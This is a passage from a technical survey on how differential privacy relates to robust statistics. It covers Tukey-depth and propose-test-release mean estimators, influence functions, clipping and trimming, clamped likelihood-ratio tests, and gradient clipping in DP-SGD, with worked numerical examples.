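In several dimensions, records have no ranking from smallest to largest, so the median needs a new definition. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the records in any half-space that contains the point. On a line, this is the smaller of the fractions on either side of the point. The deepest point, called the Tukey median, is a robust estimate of the mean of a normal distribution. For normal data, depth falls from about 1/2 near the mean to 0 outside the cloud of records.

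Depth is a convenient score for the exponential mechanism because changing one record changes n times the depth of any point by at most 1, on every dataset. But the mechanism cannot sample from the whole space, because points of depth 0 fill an infinite volume. Restricting it to a fixed box requires prior knowledge of the covariance, and in 2021 every known private method for learning the covariance to the required accuracy needed at least about d^1.5 records.

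In *Covariance-Aware Private Mean Estimation Without Private Covariance Estimation*, Brown, Gaboardi and colleagues (2021) restrict the exponential mechanism to points of depth at least 1/4. For normal data, these points form roughly an ellipsoid around the mean with the same shape as the covariance. The mechanism samples from this set without releasing the set itself, so the output adapts to the covariance without the analyst having to estimate it.

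This restricted exponential mechanism is not private on its own, because the set of candidates depends on the data. In one dimension the set is the interval between the quartiles, and changing one record can greatly change its length on some datasets. Brown and colleagues therefore run a PTR test first. They call a dataset safe if the mechanism's output distribution on it is similar to that on every neighbouring dataset. The test privately checks that many records would have to change to make the dataset unsafe. They prove that samples from a normal distribution are usually far from any unsafe dataset.

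For normal data in d dimensions with unknown mean and covariance, the number of records needed is, up to constants and a logarithm of 1/α,

n ≥ d/α² + d/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε.

The error α is in Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its standard deviation. With d = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 11,000 records, ignoring constants. Learning the whole covariance first would take about 1.1 million. The extra factor of 1/ε from the one-dimensional median does not appear here, because the score's sensitivity is 1 on every dataset and the test has to protect only the set of candidates.

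The mechanism is not computationally efficient, and it finds the mean only if the distribution is symmetric. Brown and colleagues offer a second estimator that works for all subgaussian distributions (those whose tails fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's). Like the first, it checks the data privately, then adds noise shaped like the sample covariance to the average. The privacy term in its sample size is d ln(1/δ)/(αε²), which again includes a second factor of 1/ε.

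### High-dimensional PTR and resilience

*Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (Liu, Kong and Oh, 2021) extends the approach from normal means to regression, covariance estimation and principal component analysis. Its framework, High-dimensional PTR, replaces depth with a score that the analyst designs for each problem. To score a candidate mean, the analyst computes its distance from the trimmed mean in each direction, divides by the trimmed standard deviation in that direction, and takes the largest result.

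The score uses only one-dimensional statistics because their sensitivity does not grow with d. Scoring candidates by their distance from a d-dimensional robust mean would give a sensitivity of order √d/n, compared with 1/n for the trimmed score. The number of records needed for privacy would then grow like d^1.5 instead of d.

The bound on sensitivity comes from a property called resilience. A dataset is resilient if no subset above a given size has an average far from the overall average, in any direction. In the normal sample, the top 5 percent of records average about 2.06, and no subset of that size or larger averages more. At least one of those records must be at or below 2.06, and the records that survive trimming are no larger than it. The same holds at the other end, so the surviving 9,000 records lie within a span of about 4.1, and changing one record moves their average by at most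 about 0.0005.

This argument covers only resilient datasets and candidates near the centre. The algorithm therefore samples only from candidates with a good score, and uses a PTR test to measure how many records must change before the exponential mechanism, with the proposed sensitivity, would violate differential privacy. To pass the test, the noisy count must reach (2/ε) ln(2/δ), which is about 29 records at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6.

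For a dataset to fail the test with probability at most β, the proof requires it to be (2/ε) ln(4/(δβ)) changes away from any unsafe dataset, or about 36 records for β = 5 percent. Liu and colleagues treat a dataset that differs from the original in 36 records as a corrupted sample with η = 0.36 percent. This little corruption barely changes the trimmed means and variances, so the sensitivity bound still holds for that dataset. A resilient dataset is therefore far from any unsafe one. Dwork and Lei made the same argument with strips around the quartiles, but this version works for any estimation problem with a suitable score.

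For subgaussian data, mean estimation and linear regression both need about d/α² + d/(αε) records, up to logarithms and for δ exponentially small in d, which matches known lower bounds. If the distribution has only k well-behaved moments, the second term for mean estimation becomes d/(ε α^(1+1/(k−1))), which Liu and colleagues prove is also optimal. The estimates remain accurate on corrupted data, with the best possible error. But running the test requires searching through nearby datasets, and computing the score requires searching through all directions, so the framework shows how many records suffice but is not a practical algorithm.

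### Training models with PTR

Training a neural network by stochastic gradient descent takes thousands of steps, and each one uses the data. With (ε,δ) accounting, the total δ grows at each step by the probability that a PTR test wrongly passes. Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release*, analysed PTR with Rényi differential privacy instead. This variant bounds an average of a power of the ratio between output probabilities, whereas pure differential privacy bounds the largest ratio. The privacy losses of successive steps add up, and a wrongly passed test is weighted by its probability. The new bound is tighter than direct accounting when that probability is close to the target δ, and looser when it is far smaller.

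Their training algorithm limits the length of each gradient, drops the F longest in each batch and adds up the rest. The sensitivity of this trimmed sum depends on the length of the shortest dropped gradient. The safety margin is therefore the number of dropped gradients whose length is at most the proposed bound, which is quick to compute. If the test fails, the algorithm releases the untrimmed sum with more noise instead of halting. If the loss function changes at a limited rate, training converges with up to F corrupted gradients per batch, for any F below half the batch size.

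Wang and colleagues compared PTR with adding noise scaled to the trimmed sum's global sensitivity, on three standard image datasets with up to 20 percent of the labels, images or gradients corrupted. PTR was more accurate in every setting, by 0.15 to 11.5 percentage points. On MNIST's handwritten digits, at ε = 5 with 10 percent of labels corrupted, accuracy was 94.6 percent with PTR and 89.2 percent with global-sensitivity noise. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, at ε = 10 with 20 percent of labels corrupted, PTR raised accuracy only from 52.95 to 53.11 percent.

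The corruption was random label flips and Gaussian noise, which are much weaker than an adversary who chooses the worst possible gradients. Trimming also hurt accuracy on clean data. At ε = 3 on MNIST, the baseline scored 87.5 percent on clean data and 91.3 percent with a fifth of the labels corrupted. Wang and colleagues explain that long gradients often come from genuine images that the model still misclassifies, and that trimming removes more of these when the data is clean.

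## How do influence functions set the amount of privacy noise?

Propose-test-release and smooth sensitivity both require searching over datasets near the analyst's own, which is often computationally hard. The influence function, an older tool from robust statistics, is a derivative that approximates the effect of a single record on an estimate. For a well-behaved estimator, this derivative determines how much noise privacy requires.

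### The effect of one record

Many estimators are functions T of a distribution. The sample average, for example, is the mean of the empirical distribution F_n, which gives each of the n records probability 1/n. The influence function of T at a distribution F measures how fast T changes when a small mass t moves to a point x:

IF(x; T, F) = lim_{t→0} [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_x) − T(F)]/t,

where Δ_x is the distribution with all its mass at x. The gross-error sensitivity γ(T, F) is the largest absolute value of IF(x; T, F) over all x.

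Adding a record at x puts a mass of about 1/n at that point, so it moves the estimate by about IF(x; T, F)/n, which is at most γ/n. Replacing a record removes the old record's influence and adds the new one's, so it moves the estimate by at most about 2γ/n.

At the standard normal distribution, the mean of the mixture is tx, so the mean's influence function is x, which is unbounded. For the median, a mass t to the right of centre moves the median up past t/2 of probability. The density at the centre is 0.399, so the influence is 1/(2 · 0.399), or about 1.25.

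Huber's estimator is a compromise between the two. It solves Σψ(x_i − θ) = 0, where ψ(r) equals r between −c and c and stays at −c or c outside that range. Its influence function is ψ(x) divided by the probability that a record lies within c of the centre. With c = 1.345, this probability is 0.821 and the largest influence is 1.345/0.821, or about 1.64.

| 10,000 standard normal draws | Mean | Median | Huber, c = 1.345 |
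|---|---|---|---|
| Gross-error sensitivity γ | unbounded | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| Largest effect of replacing one record, 2γ/n | unbounded | 0.00025 | 0.00033 |
| Typical sampling error | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.0103 |

### Upper and lower bounds on private error

Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012), in *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, proved that the error of a private estimator must grow with γ. Their lower bound covers every (ε,δ)-private algorithm with ε below (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, and δ below ε/23. Let ρ = (1/n)⌈ln 2/(2ε)⌉, and let γ_ρ be the gross-error sensitivity computed with the contaminating mass fixed at ρ instead of taken to zero. For every F there is a distribution G, within total variation distance ρ of F, such that the algorithm's expected error is at least ργ_ρ(T, F)/16 on samples from F or on samples from G. The bound needs two distributions because an algorithm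 that ignores the data and always outputs T(F) is private and has no error on F.

The proof takes G to be F with a mass ρ moved to the most influential point. Moving each record to that point with probability ρ turns a sample from F into a sample from G. At least half the time, no more than ρn records move. By group privacy, the algorithm behaves similarly on both samples, so its output cannot be close to T(F) on one and to T(G) on the other.

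With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ρn is four records. For the mean of normal records restricted to between −10 and 10, the bound is 0.00025, and for the median it is an eighth of that. The constant is loose, since the Laplace mechanism for this mean adds noise of scale 0.02. The result is useful for its order of magnitude, γ/(εn).

Under pure differential privacy, a bounded γ is not enough. If T can take any value in an interval of length R, Chaudhuri and Hsu show that some distribution in the family forces an expected error of at least R/(4(2 + e^(εn))). With εn = 10,000, the denominator exceeds e^(10,000), so in practice the bound matters only for tiny samples or an unbounded range.

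Their upper bound uses noise scaled to smooth sensitivity, which is private on every dataset. For accuracy, they assume that R is finite and that γ_{1/n}(T, G) is at most some constant Γ_n for all G close to F, meaning that the two cumulative distribution functions differ by at most √(2 ln(2/β)/n). With probability at least 1 − β, the smooth sensitivity is then at most the larger of

2Γ_n/n and R · exp(−b(√(n ln(2/β)/2) − 1)), where b = ε/(2 ln(1/δ)).

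Once the first term exceeds the second, privacy adds an error of order Γ_n/(εn), which matches the lower bound when Γ_n is close to γ. For Huber's estimator with R = 20, ε = 1, δ = 10^-6 and β = 5 percent, the first term doesn't exceed the second until there are about 70,000 records. At 10,000 records, the first term is 0.0003 and the second is 0.15.

The condition on Γ_n also excludes the median. A distribution very close to the normal can have a gap at its centre, and a mass of 1/n can move the median across that gap. Chaudhuri and Hsu give the median of uniform data as an example with constant Γ_n, but this is correct only if the nearby distributions are all uniform. Smooth sensitivity covers every dataset, so the median's noise grows like 1/ε² under that method.

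Chaudhuri and Hsu also give a faster algorithm for estimators like Huber's. It uses the exponential mechanism and scores each candidate θ by how far Σψ(x_i − θ) is from zero. One record changes this sum by a bounded amount on every dataset, so the algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy. In the normal example with ε = 1 and R = 20, by their theorem, about 16,000 records are enough to keep the extra error below 0.01 with 85 percent probability.

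### Private M-estimators and tests

Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-preserving parametric inference*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, replaced smooth sensitivity with the gross-error sensitivity of the analyst's own sample. The method covers M-estimators, which solve an equation ΣΨ(x_i, θ) = 0. This class includes Huber's estimator and maximum likelihood. The influence function of an M-estimator is M^(-1)Ψ(x, θ), where M is minus the average derivative of Ψ with respect to θ, so a bounded Ψ gives a bounded influence function. The algorithm releases

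T(F_n) + γ(T, F_n) · (5√(2 ln n · ln(2/δ))/(εn)) · Z,

where Z is standard normal noise. The factor √(ln n) makes the noise large enough to cover the smooth sensitivity once n is large.

For Huber's estimator in the normal example, with ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.013, slightly more than the sampling error. The noise shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so with a million records the noise is a sixth of the sampling error. As n goes to infinity, the private estimator has the same limiting distribution as the non-private one.

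Avella-Medina applies the same formula to p-values from three classical tests. The Wald test compares an estimate with its standard error. The score test measures how far the estimating equation is from zero at the hypothesised value, and the likelihood-ratio test compares the model's fit with and without the hypothesis. When Ψ is bounded, a small amount of contamination changes the private tests' false-positive rate and power only slightly.

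Privacy requires more noise for tests than for estimates, because a p-value depends on the estimate divided by its standard error, and one record can change that ratio by an amount of order 1/√n. In the normal example with ε = 1, a Wald p-value of 0.05 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, which makes a 5 percent threshold nearly meaningless. With a million records, the standard deviation is still 0.019.

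The paper's experiments show less error than its noise formula implies. In simulated regressions with 200 records and ε = 0.1, the private test's false-positive rate nearly matched that of the non-private robust test, even though the formula would add noise with a standard deviation well above 1 to a p-value of 0.05. In a regression on 250,070 house sales, also at ε = 0.1, the reported error in an intercept of $118,479 was about $17. The errors are possibly this small because the printed influence function for regression omits the scale of the residuals, which the formula for Huber's estimator includes. This scale is large for house prices in dollars, so noise computed without it would be far too small to protect privacy.

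### Where the derivative misleads

The derivative can be small on a dataset where changing one record moves the estimate a long way. One example is Huber's estimator with c = 1.345 on the earlier dataset of 5,001 zeros and 4,999 Λs. The estimate is just below 1.345, about half the records lie within c of it, and γ(T, F_n) is 2.69. At ε = 1, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.022. If one zero becomes Λ, every value between 1.345 and Λ − 1.345 solves the estimator's equation. An algorithm that takes the midpoint would then return Λ/2, and the noise is too small to hide the change.

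Avella-Medina excludes such datasets by assuming that, once n is large enough, the eigenvalues of M lie between two positive constants on every dataset the analyst might have. For Huber's estimator, M is the fraction of records within c of the estimate. This fraction is zero when half the records are 0 and half are Λ. The privacy theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which grows like 1/ε².

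The user of a private system cannot inspect the data to check this assumption, so Avella-Medina suggests letting the algorithm halt and output "No Reply" when the assumption fails. The check would have to be private too, as in PTR. Chaudhuri and Hsu avoid the restriction because smooth sensitivity already accounts for unusual datasets nearby, but their approach takes more computing time.

An exact count of records avoids relying on the derivative. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define this quantity as the smallest fraction of records that must change to move an estimate by at least a chosen amount B. The classical breakdown point is the limit as B goes to infinity. For estimators like Huber's, they derive an exact formula from the sorted records x_(1) ≤ … ≤ x_(n). An adversary who changes k records can raise the estimate θ̂ by at least B exactly when

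Σ_{i>k} ψ(x_(i) − θ̂ − B) + kψ(∞) ≥ 0.

The adversary's best upward move is to make the k smallest records enormous. A mirror-image formula covers downward moves. For the dataset with 5,001 zeros, the formula gives k = 1 even when B is enormous, so it shows a danger that the derivative misses.

On ordinary data the two measures agree closely for small corruptions. Changing 1 percent of a normal sample moves Huber's estimate by about 0.033 under either calculation. When 40 percent is changed, the exact shift is about 1.64, while the influence function gives 1.31.

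Ke and Avella Medina note that Avella-Medina and Brunel's version of PTR relies on essentially the same count. The formula makes the count quick to compute for Huber's estimator, although the paper does not propose a private algorithm. Ke and Avella Medina have only upper and lower bounds on the count when the analyst must also estimate the scale of the data. They also provide a bootstrap method for measuring how much the count varies from sample to sample.

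They extend the idea to tests by counting how many records an adversary must change to reverse a decision. Suppose Huber's estimate from 10,000 records is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.0103. A test at the 5 percent level rejects a mean of zero, but changing about 30 records would reverse the result.

### Is privacy weaker or stronger than robustness?

Avella-Medina concludes that differential privacy is "a weaker stability requirement than infinitesimal robustness", where infinitesimal robustness means having a bounded influence function. Asi and colleagues instead call differential privacy "a more stringent requirement" than robustness. Both claims hold because they compare different definitions.

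Avella-Medina asks how stable an estimator must be before noise can make it private. A bounded influence function is enough, under the conditions above, but it is not necessary in the limit. For example, the constant c in Huber's estimator can grow like n^(1/4), so that it is 10 for 10,000 records and 100 for 100 million. This gives a sequence of estimators, each with a bounded influence function, but the bound grows without limit as n grows. The noise is proportional to c/n, so it still shrinks faster than the sampling error. A version of Chaudhuri and Hsu's lower bound suggests that the private estimate can be informative only if γ grows at most in proportion to εn.

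Asi and colleagues instead compare what the two definitions require of an algorithm's final output at a fixed n. By that comparison, the median without noise counts as robust but not private. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) makes the same comparison.

| | Avella-Medina | Asi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of robustness | bounded influence function as n grows | error at most α after any change to ηn records of a typical sample |
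| Where privacy must hold | datasets that meet the condition on M | every dataset |
| Separating example | Huber's estimator with growing c, plus noise | the median without noise |
| Conclusion | privacy is weaker | privacy is stronger |

### Noise during the optimisation

Adding noise while computing the estimate, instead of afterwards, removes the need for a condition on M. For Huber's estimator, each step of noisy gradient descent moves θ by the average of ψ(x_i − θ) plus fresh normal noise. Replacing one record changes this average by at most 2c/n, for any θ and any values of the other records. The algorithm is therefore private even on the zeros and Λs, although its estimate may be useless for that data.

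In the normal example, ten steps are enough if the starting point is within a few units of the mean. If each step's noise is 5√10 times the sensitivity, the whole run has the same privacy guarantee as one release with noise five times the sensitivity, which is an ε of about 0.83 at δ = 10^-6. The final noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0043, a third of what Avella-Medina's formula gives at ε = 1.

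Avella-Medina, Bradshaw and Loh (2023) combined robust statistics with noisy gradient descent for estimation and inference. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting to Noise Tails in Private Linear Regression*, adapt this framework to regressions whose errors may be skewed or heavy-tailed. They assume only that the errors have mean zero and bounded variance given the covariates.

A fixed c causes bias when errors are skewed. For exponential data with mean 1, Huber's estimator with c = 1.345 converges to 0.89. Raising c to 5 reduces the bias from 0.11 to 0.0025, but makes the sensitivity, and therefore the noise, 3.7 times as large. Even without privacy, statisticians let c grow with the sample size to balance bias against robustness. Chang and colleagues include the effect of privacy in this balance, and recommend choosing c according to the effective sample size under privacy.

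The best constant also depends on how many moments the errors have. The analysis gives the resulting error rates for heavy-tailed and subgaussian errors, and the subgaussian rates are close to optimal. For regressions with many covariates but few nonzero coefficients, a version of the method keeps only the largest coefficients after each noisy step.

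## Do clipping and trimming serve privacy and robustness alike?

Clipping, trimming and winsorising are simple ways to protect an average from extreme records. Clipping moves every value outside a chosen interval to the nearest end of that interval. Trimming drops a fixed number of the smallest and largest records. Winsorising instead replaces each of those records with the nearest value that trimming would have kept, which is a quantile of the sample.

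The records 1, 2, 4, 7 and 100 have a mean of 22.8. Clipping them to the interval from 0 to 10 gives a mean of 4.8. Trimming one record at each end gives 4.3, and Winsorising one at each end gives 4.4. If the 7 also becomes 100, the clipped mean rises only to 5.4, but the trimmed mean jumps to 35.3 and the Winsorised mean to 41.6. Trimming and Winsorising take their bounds from the sample, so another extreme record can move a bound, but the clipping interval, which the analyst chose, does not change.

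### Bias against noise

Suppose an analyst clips every record to the interval from −C to C and averages the n results. Changing one record moves its clipped value by at most 2C, and so moves the average by at most 2C/n. This bound holds on every dataset, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2C/(nε) makes the clipped mean ε-differentially private without first testing the dataset. By the same argument, an adversary who corrupts a fraction η of the records can move the clipped mean by at most 2Cη.

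Clipping at a small C requires little noise but distorts the mean of skewed data. For example, if 10,000 independent records each exceed x with probability 1/x³, for every x ≥ 1, the true mean is 1.5 and the sample average is typically off by 0.0087. Clipping at C lowers the mean by the integral of 1/x³ from C to infinity, which is 1/(2C²).

| C | Records above C, on average | Bias | Noise scale, ε = 1 | Noise scale, ε = 0.1 |
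|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.0016 | 0.016 |
| 17 | 2 | 0.0017 | 0.0034 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The sum of the bias and the noise scale is smallest when C³ = nε/2, which gives C ≈ 17 at ε = 1 and C ≈ 8 at ε = 0.1. At the best C, about 2/ε records lie above the bound.

An analyst who worries about corruption instead of privacy minimises 1/(2C²) + 2Cη by setting C³ = 1/(2η). With 1 percent of records corrupted, this gives C ≈ 3.7 and an error bound of 0.11 before sampling error. The value that suits privacy at ε = 1, C ≈ 17, gives a bound of 0.34. The two choices of C agree only when η = 1/(nε), which is when the adversary controls about 1/ε records. Clipping helps with both privacy and robustness, but an interval tuned for privacy is usually too wide to protect well against a fixed percentage of bad records.

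### Private means of heavy-tailed data

Kamath, Singhal and Ullman (2020), in *Private Mean Estimation of Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, worked out this trade-off for every distribution whose k-th central moment, E|X − μ|^k, is at most 1, for k ≥ 2. Clipping at a distance C from the mean then causes a bias of order C^(−(k−1)). To keep the bias below α, C must be about α^(−1/(k−1)). To keep the noise, of order C/(nε), below α as well, n must be at least about 1/(ε α^(k/(k−1))). If the analyst knows that the mean lies between −R and R, the total number of records needed is, up to constants,

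n = 1/α² + 1/(ε α^(k/(k−1))) + (ln R)/ε.

Without privacy, only the sampling term 1/α² remains, and it is the same for every k ≥ 2. Privacy adds a second term that depends on k, the number of finite moments. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the sampling term is 10,000, and the second term is 100,000 for k = 2, 10,000 for k = 3 and about 4,600 for k = 4.

No private algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the second term, the proof compares a distribution that always equals 0 with one that occasionally takes a large value. With k = 2 and α = 0.01, the large value is 100 and its probability is 1 in 10,000, so the means differ by 0.01. A sample of 10,000 records from the second distribution contains only about one nonzero record, and at ε = 0.1 a private algorithm's output cannot depend strongly on fewer than about ten records. An adversary who can corrupt slightly more than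 1 in 10,000 records can usually change every nonzero record to 0, so the two distributions are hard for robust estimators to tell apart too.

The clipping interval has to lie near the mean, and choosing it by looking at the data would leak information. Kamath and colleagues choose it with a private histogram:

1. Divide the possible range into buckets of width 20 · α^(−1/(k−1)).
2. Count the records in each bucket, using differentially private counts.
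3. Take the fullest bucket and extend it by its own width on each side.
4. Clip a fresh set of records to this interval, average them and add Laplace noise scaled to the interval's length.

To make failure rare, the algorithm repeats these steps on separate groups of records and takes the median of the answers. Each record belongs to only one group, so the repetition does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The histogram also resists corruption, because an adversary would have to move at least a tenth of the records to make a distant bucket the fullest.

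The constants are better suited to the proof than to practical use. For k = 2 and α = 0.01, the final interval is 6,000 units long, so at ε = 1 each group needs 600,000 records to reduce the noise scale to 0.01.

In *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses*, Chen, Pasupathy and Awan (2026) instead clip at privately estimated quantiles, which amounts to private Winsorising. Their algorithm finds a quantile by repeatedly halving a search range, using a noisy count of the records below the midpoint to choose which half to keep. They use Gaussian differential privacy, which at parameter 1 makes neighbouring datasets at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. For the 10,000 normal draws from earlier sections and a search range from −10 to 10, the algorithm locates a quantile to within about 22 ranks in over 90% of runs, using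 34 halvings.

The error bound requires enough halvings to make the final bins so narrow that no two records share one. An earlier version, by Huang and colleagues in 2021, searched only over whole numbers. Chen and colleagues show that its claimed error bound was wrong, since an error of one bin can mean an error of many ranks.

Trimming has unbounded global sensitivity, so the noise must be set some other way. The 2009 trimmed mean used propose-test-release. Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, clip the trimmed mean to a known range [a, b] and add noise scaled to its smooth sensitivity. Their guarantee is concentrated differential privacy, which is weaker than pure privacy but stronger than approximate privacy. Under smooth sensitivity, it allows noise with much lighter tails than pure privacy does.

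For symmetric subgaussian data with scale σ, the expected squared error is at most

σ²/n + (σ²/n²) · O(ln((b − a)/σ)/ε + (ln n)/ε²).

The first term is the error without privacy. For 10,000 records between −10 and 10, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about a tenth of the first, ignoring constants.

For any distribution with finite variance, the same algorithm with different settings has an expected squared error of order σ²/n times (1/ε² + ln(n(b − a)/σ)/ε), and the analyst needs only a lower bound on σ, not its exact value. Privacy now multiplies the sampling error instead of adding a smaller term to it. As Kamath and colleagues point out, the algorithm therefore needs roughly 1/(α²ε²) records for an error of α, whereas clipping needs 1/(α²ε), a tenfold difference at ε = 0.1.

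Symmetry helps because trimming both ends of a symmetric distribution leaves the mean unchanged. In the skewed example above, trimming 5 percent at each end gives an estimate that converges to 1.38 instead of 1.5, an error thirteen times the sampling error at n = 10,000. Winsorising the same records gives 1.43. Trimming fewer records reduces the bias but makes the average more sensitive.

### Clamped likelihood ratios

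Robust and private methods resemble each other most closely in simple hypothesis testing. The analyst knows two distributions, P and Q, and must decide which one produced the data. Without privacy or corruption, the best test multiplies the ratios P(x)/Q(x) over all records and compares the product with a threshold. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, observed that a single ratio near zero or infinity can overturn this test. He replaced the product with

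T′ = Π max(c′, min(c″, P(x_i)/Q(x_i))),

which confines every record's ratio to the interval from c′ to c″.

The corrupted fraction η determines these two bounds. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, set out the equations, in which P[·] and Q[·] are probabilities under the two distributions:

(1 − η) · {Q[P/Q < c″] + P[P/Q ≥ c″]/c″} = 1,

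(1 − η) · {P[P/Q > c′] + c′ · Q[P/Q ≤ c′]} = 1.

The clamping thresholds in Huber's test come from a worst case. Among all contaminated versions of P and Q, one pair is the hardest to tell apart, and its likelihood ratio is the clamped ratio. The equations for the thresholds ensure that the probabilities in each distribution of that pair add up to 1. Huber proved that his test has the smallest possible worst-case error.

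Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, found that the best private test has nearly the same form. It computes

S = Σ max(−ε′, min(ε, ln(P(x_i)/Q(x_i)))) + Laplace noise of scale 2,

and chooses P if S is positive. Here ε′ is at most ε, so one record changes the sum by at most 2ε, and noise of scale 2 makes the test ε-differentially private. Another version adds no explicit noise. It chooses P with probability e^(s/2)/(1 + e^(s/2)), where s is the clamped sum, which is an application of the exponential mechanism. Both versions need only a constant factor more records than the best possible private test, for every P and Q.

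Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and 0. The logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is then x − 1/2, and the clamps are symmetric.

| Test | Clamp on the log-ratio | Share of records from Q that it clamps |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, η = 0.1 percent | ±2.31 | 4 percent |
| Huber, η = 1 percent | ±1.58 | 16 percent |
| Huber, η = 10 percent | ±0.62 | 58 percent |
| Private, ε = 1 | ±1 | 38 percent |
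| Private, ε = 0.1 | ±0.1 | 93 percent |

The clamps differ because Huber's limit the total influence of ηn bad records, so they depend on η and on how P and Q overlap, and they loosen as η shrinks. The private clamp limits how much any single record, however ordinary, can change the odds of the answer, so its upper end is ε for every P and Q. Its lower end, −ε′, is set so that clamping removes the same amount of probability from P as from Q.

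That amount, τ, also determines how many records the private test needs. Canonne and colleagues split P into a part P′ with weight 1 − τ and a remainder with weight τ, and split Q in the same way. The log-ratio of P′ to Q′ always lies between −ε′ and ε, while the remainders have no values in common. The required number of records is of order

1/(ετ + (1 − τ)H²(P′, Q′)),

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how easily a non-private test can tell two distributions apart. A test can succeed by collecting about 1/ε records from the remainders, or by telling P′ from Q′, which needs no extra data for privacy because the ratio is already bounded.

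Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) note in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that P′ and Q′ look "remarkably similar" to Huber's worst-case pair. But P′ and Q′ remove probability where the ratio is extreme, whereas Huber's pair adds it.

A test that is optimal up to a constant factor can still need more records than necessary. At ε = 0.1, the private test in the normal example does little more than count how many records exceed 1/2. In large samples, a test based only on that count needs about 58 percent more records than the full likelihood ratio. Chen and colleagues criticise the fixed clamp for this kind of loss and instead clamp the log-ratios at private quantiles, which lets the interval widen as the noise becomes less important. In large samples, their test needs essentially no more records than the best non-private one, provided the log-ratios do not have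 heavy tails.

The number of records needed also depends differently on η and ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a tiny relative increase in η can multiply the sample size of a robust test by a power of the original size, while the sample size of a private test always changes smoothly with ε. A pair of distributions adapted from Canonne and colleagues helps explain this. P produces 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each. Q produces 0 with probability 0.002, 1 with probability 0.509 and 2 with probability 0.489.

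Without privacy or corruption, a test can look for zeros, which takes about 1,000 records, ignoring constants. A private test can require about 1/ε zeros, or it can compare the numbers of ones and twos. The better of these methods takes about 1,000 records at ε = 1, 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and 20,000 at ε = 0.01. But an adversary who can corrupt a fraction η = 0.1 percent of the records can add zeros to samples from P and remove them from samples from Q until zeros are equally common in both. Collecting more data does not help, because the number of corrupted records grows with the sample. The robust test therefore has to compare ones and twos, which takes about 10,000 records.

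Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that a robust test designed for a value of η that is slightly too small can fail completely, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1 in large samples. A private test does not carry this risk, because its designer chooses ε, whereas η is an unknown property of the data.

### Clipping gradients

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) uses clipped means to train models. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss separately for each example in a batch. It shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, adds the gradients together and adds Gaussian noise proportional to C. It then divides by the batch size and moves the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. Ordinary gradient clipping often shortens only the combined gradient of a batch, which does not limit each example's contribution.

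Clipping limits how much one example can change a single step, and the noise is large enough to hide that example's effect over the whole run. Suppose training takes 100 steps, each using all 10,000 examples, with a clipping threshold of C = 1 and a step size of 1. Replacing one example changes a step by at most 0.0002. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step gives an overall ε of about 0.83 at δ = 10^-6. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, and the replacement has directly changed the result by at most 0.02.

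100 coordinated examples can contribute up to 2 in a direction of their choice, which is twenty times the noise. Their total contribution grows in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. Honest examples may pull the parameters back, but clipping alone does not guarantee that they will.

Clipping can also cause a bias on clean data that more training does not remove. If the model is a single number fitted by squared error, training with clipped gradients converges to Huber's estimator instead of the mean, and Huber's estimator is biased when the data are skewed.

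Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* that standard gradient clipping does not, in general, protect a classifier from wrong labels. For a linear classifier whose inputs all have the same length, clipping each example's gradient is equivalent to "Huberising" the loss, which means replacing it with a straight line for badly misclassified examples. This limits the influence of a wrong label, but that influence does not shrink as the label becomes more implausible.

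Their alternative, the partially Huberised loss, equals the usual loss −ln p until p, the probability the model assigns to the given label, falls below a threshold. Below the threshold, it follows the tangent line at that point. Suppose the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.001. Under the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the model's score has a magnitude of 0.999. Clipping at 0.5 reduces this to 0.5, which is still five times the gradient for a correct label with p = 0.9. The partially Huberised loss with a threshold of 0.1 reduces the wrong label's gradient to 0.01 and leaves the correct label's unchanged.

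Mizrahi, Yüksel and Marlen Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, summarise the claims of the paper they replicated: that some patterns of label noise defeat Huberised losses but not partially Huberised ones, and that the new losses perform well on real datasets in which every label is equally likely to be wrong.

The partially Huberised loss acts like a gradual form of trimming, so a correct label on an unusual example also has less influence if the model assigns that label a low probability. The loss does not provide privacy by itself either, because the gradient also grows with the norm of the input. DP-SGD can still use it without changing the privacy proof, since clipping limits each gradient whatever the loss.

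## Can every robust estimator be converted into a private one?

Any robust estimator that tolerates enough corrupted records has a private counterpart with nearly the same accuracy, provided the analyst knows a bounded region containing the parameter. Under approximate differential privacy, the analyst does not need to know such a region.

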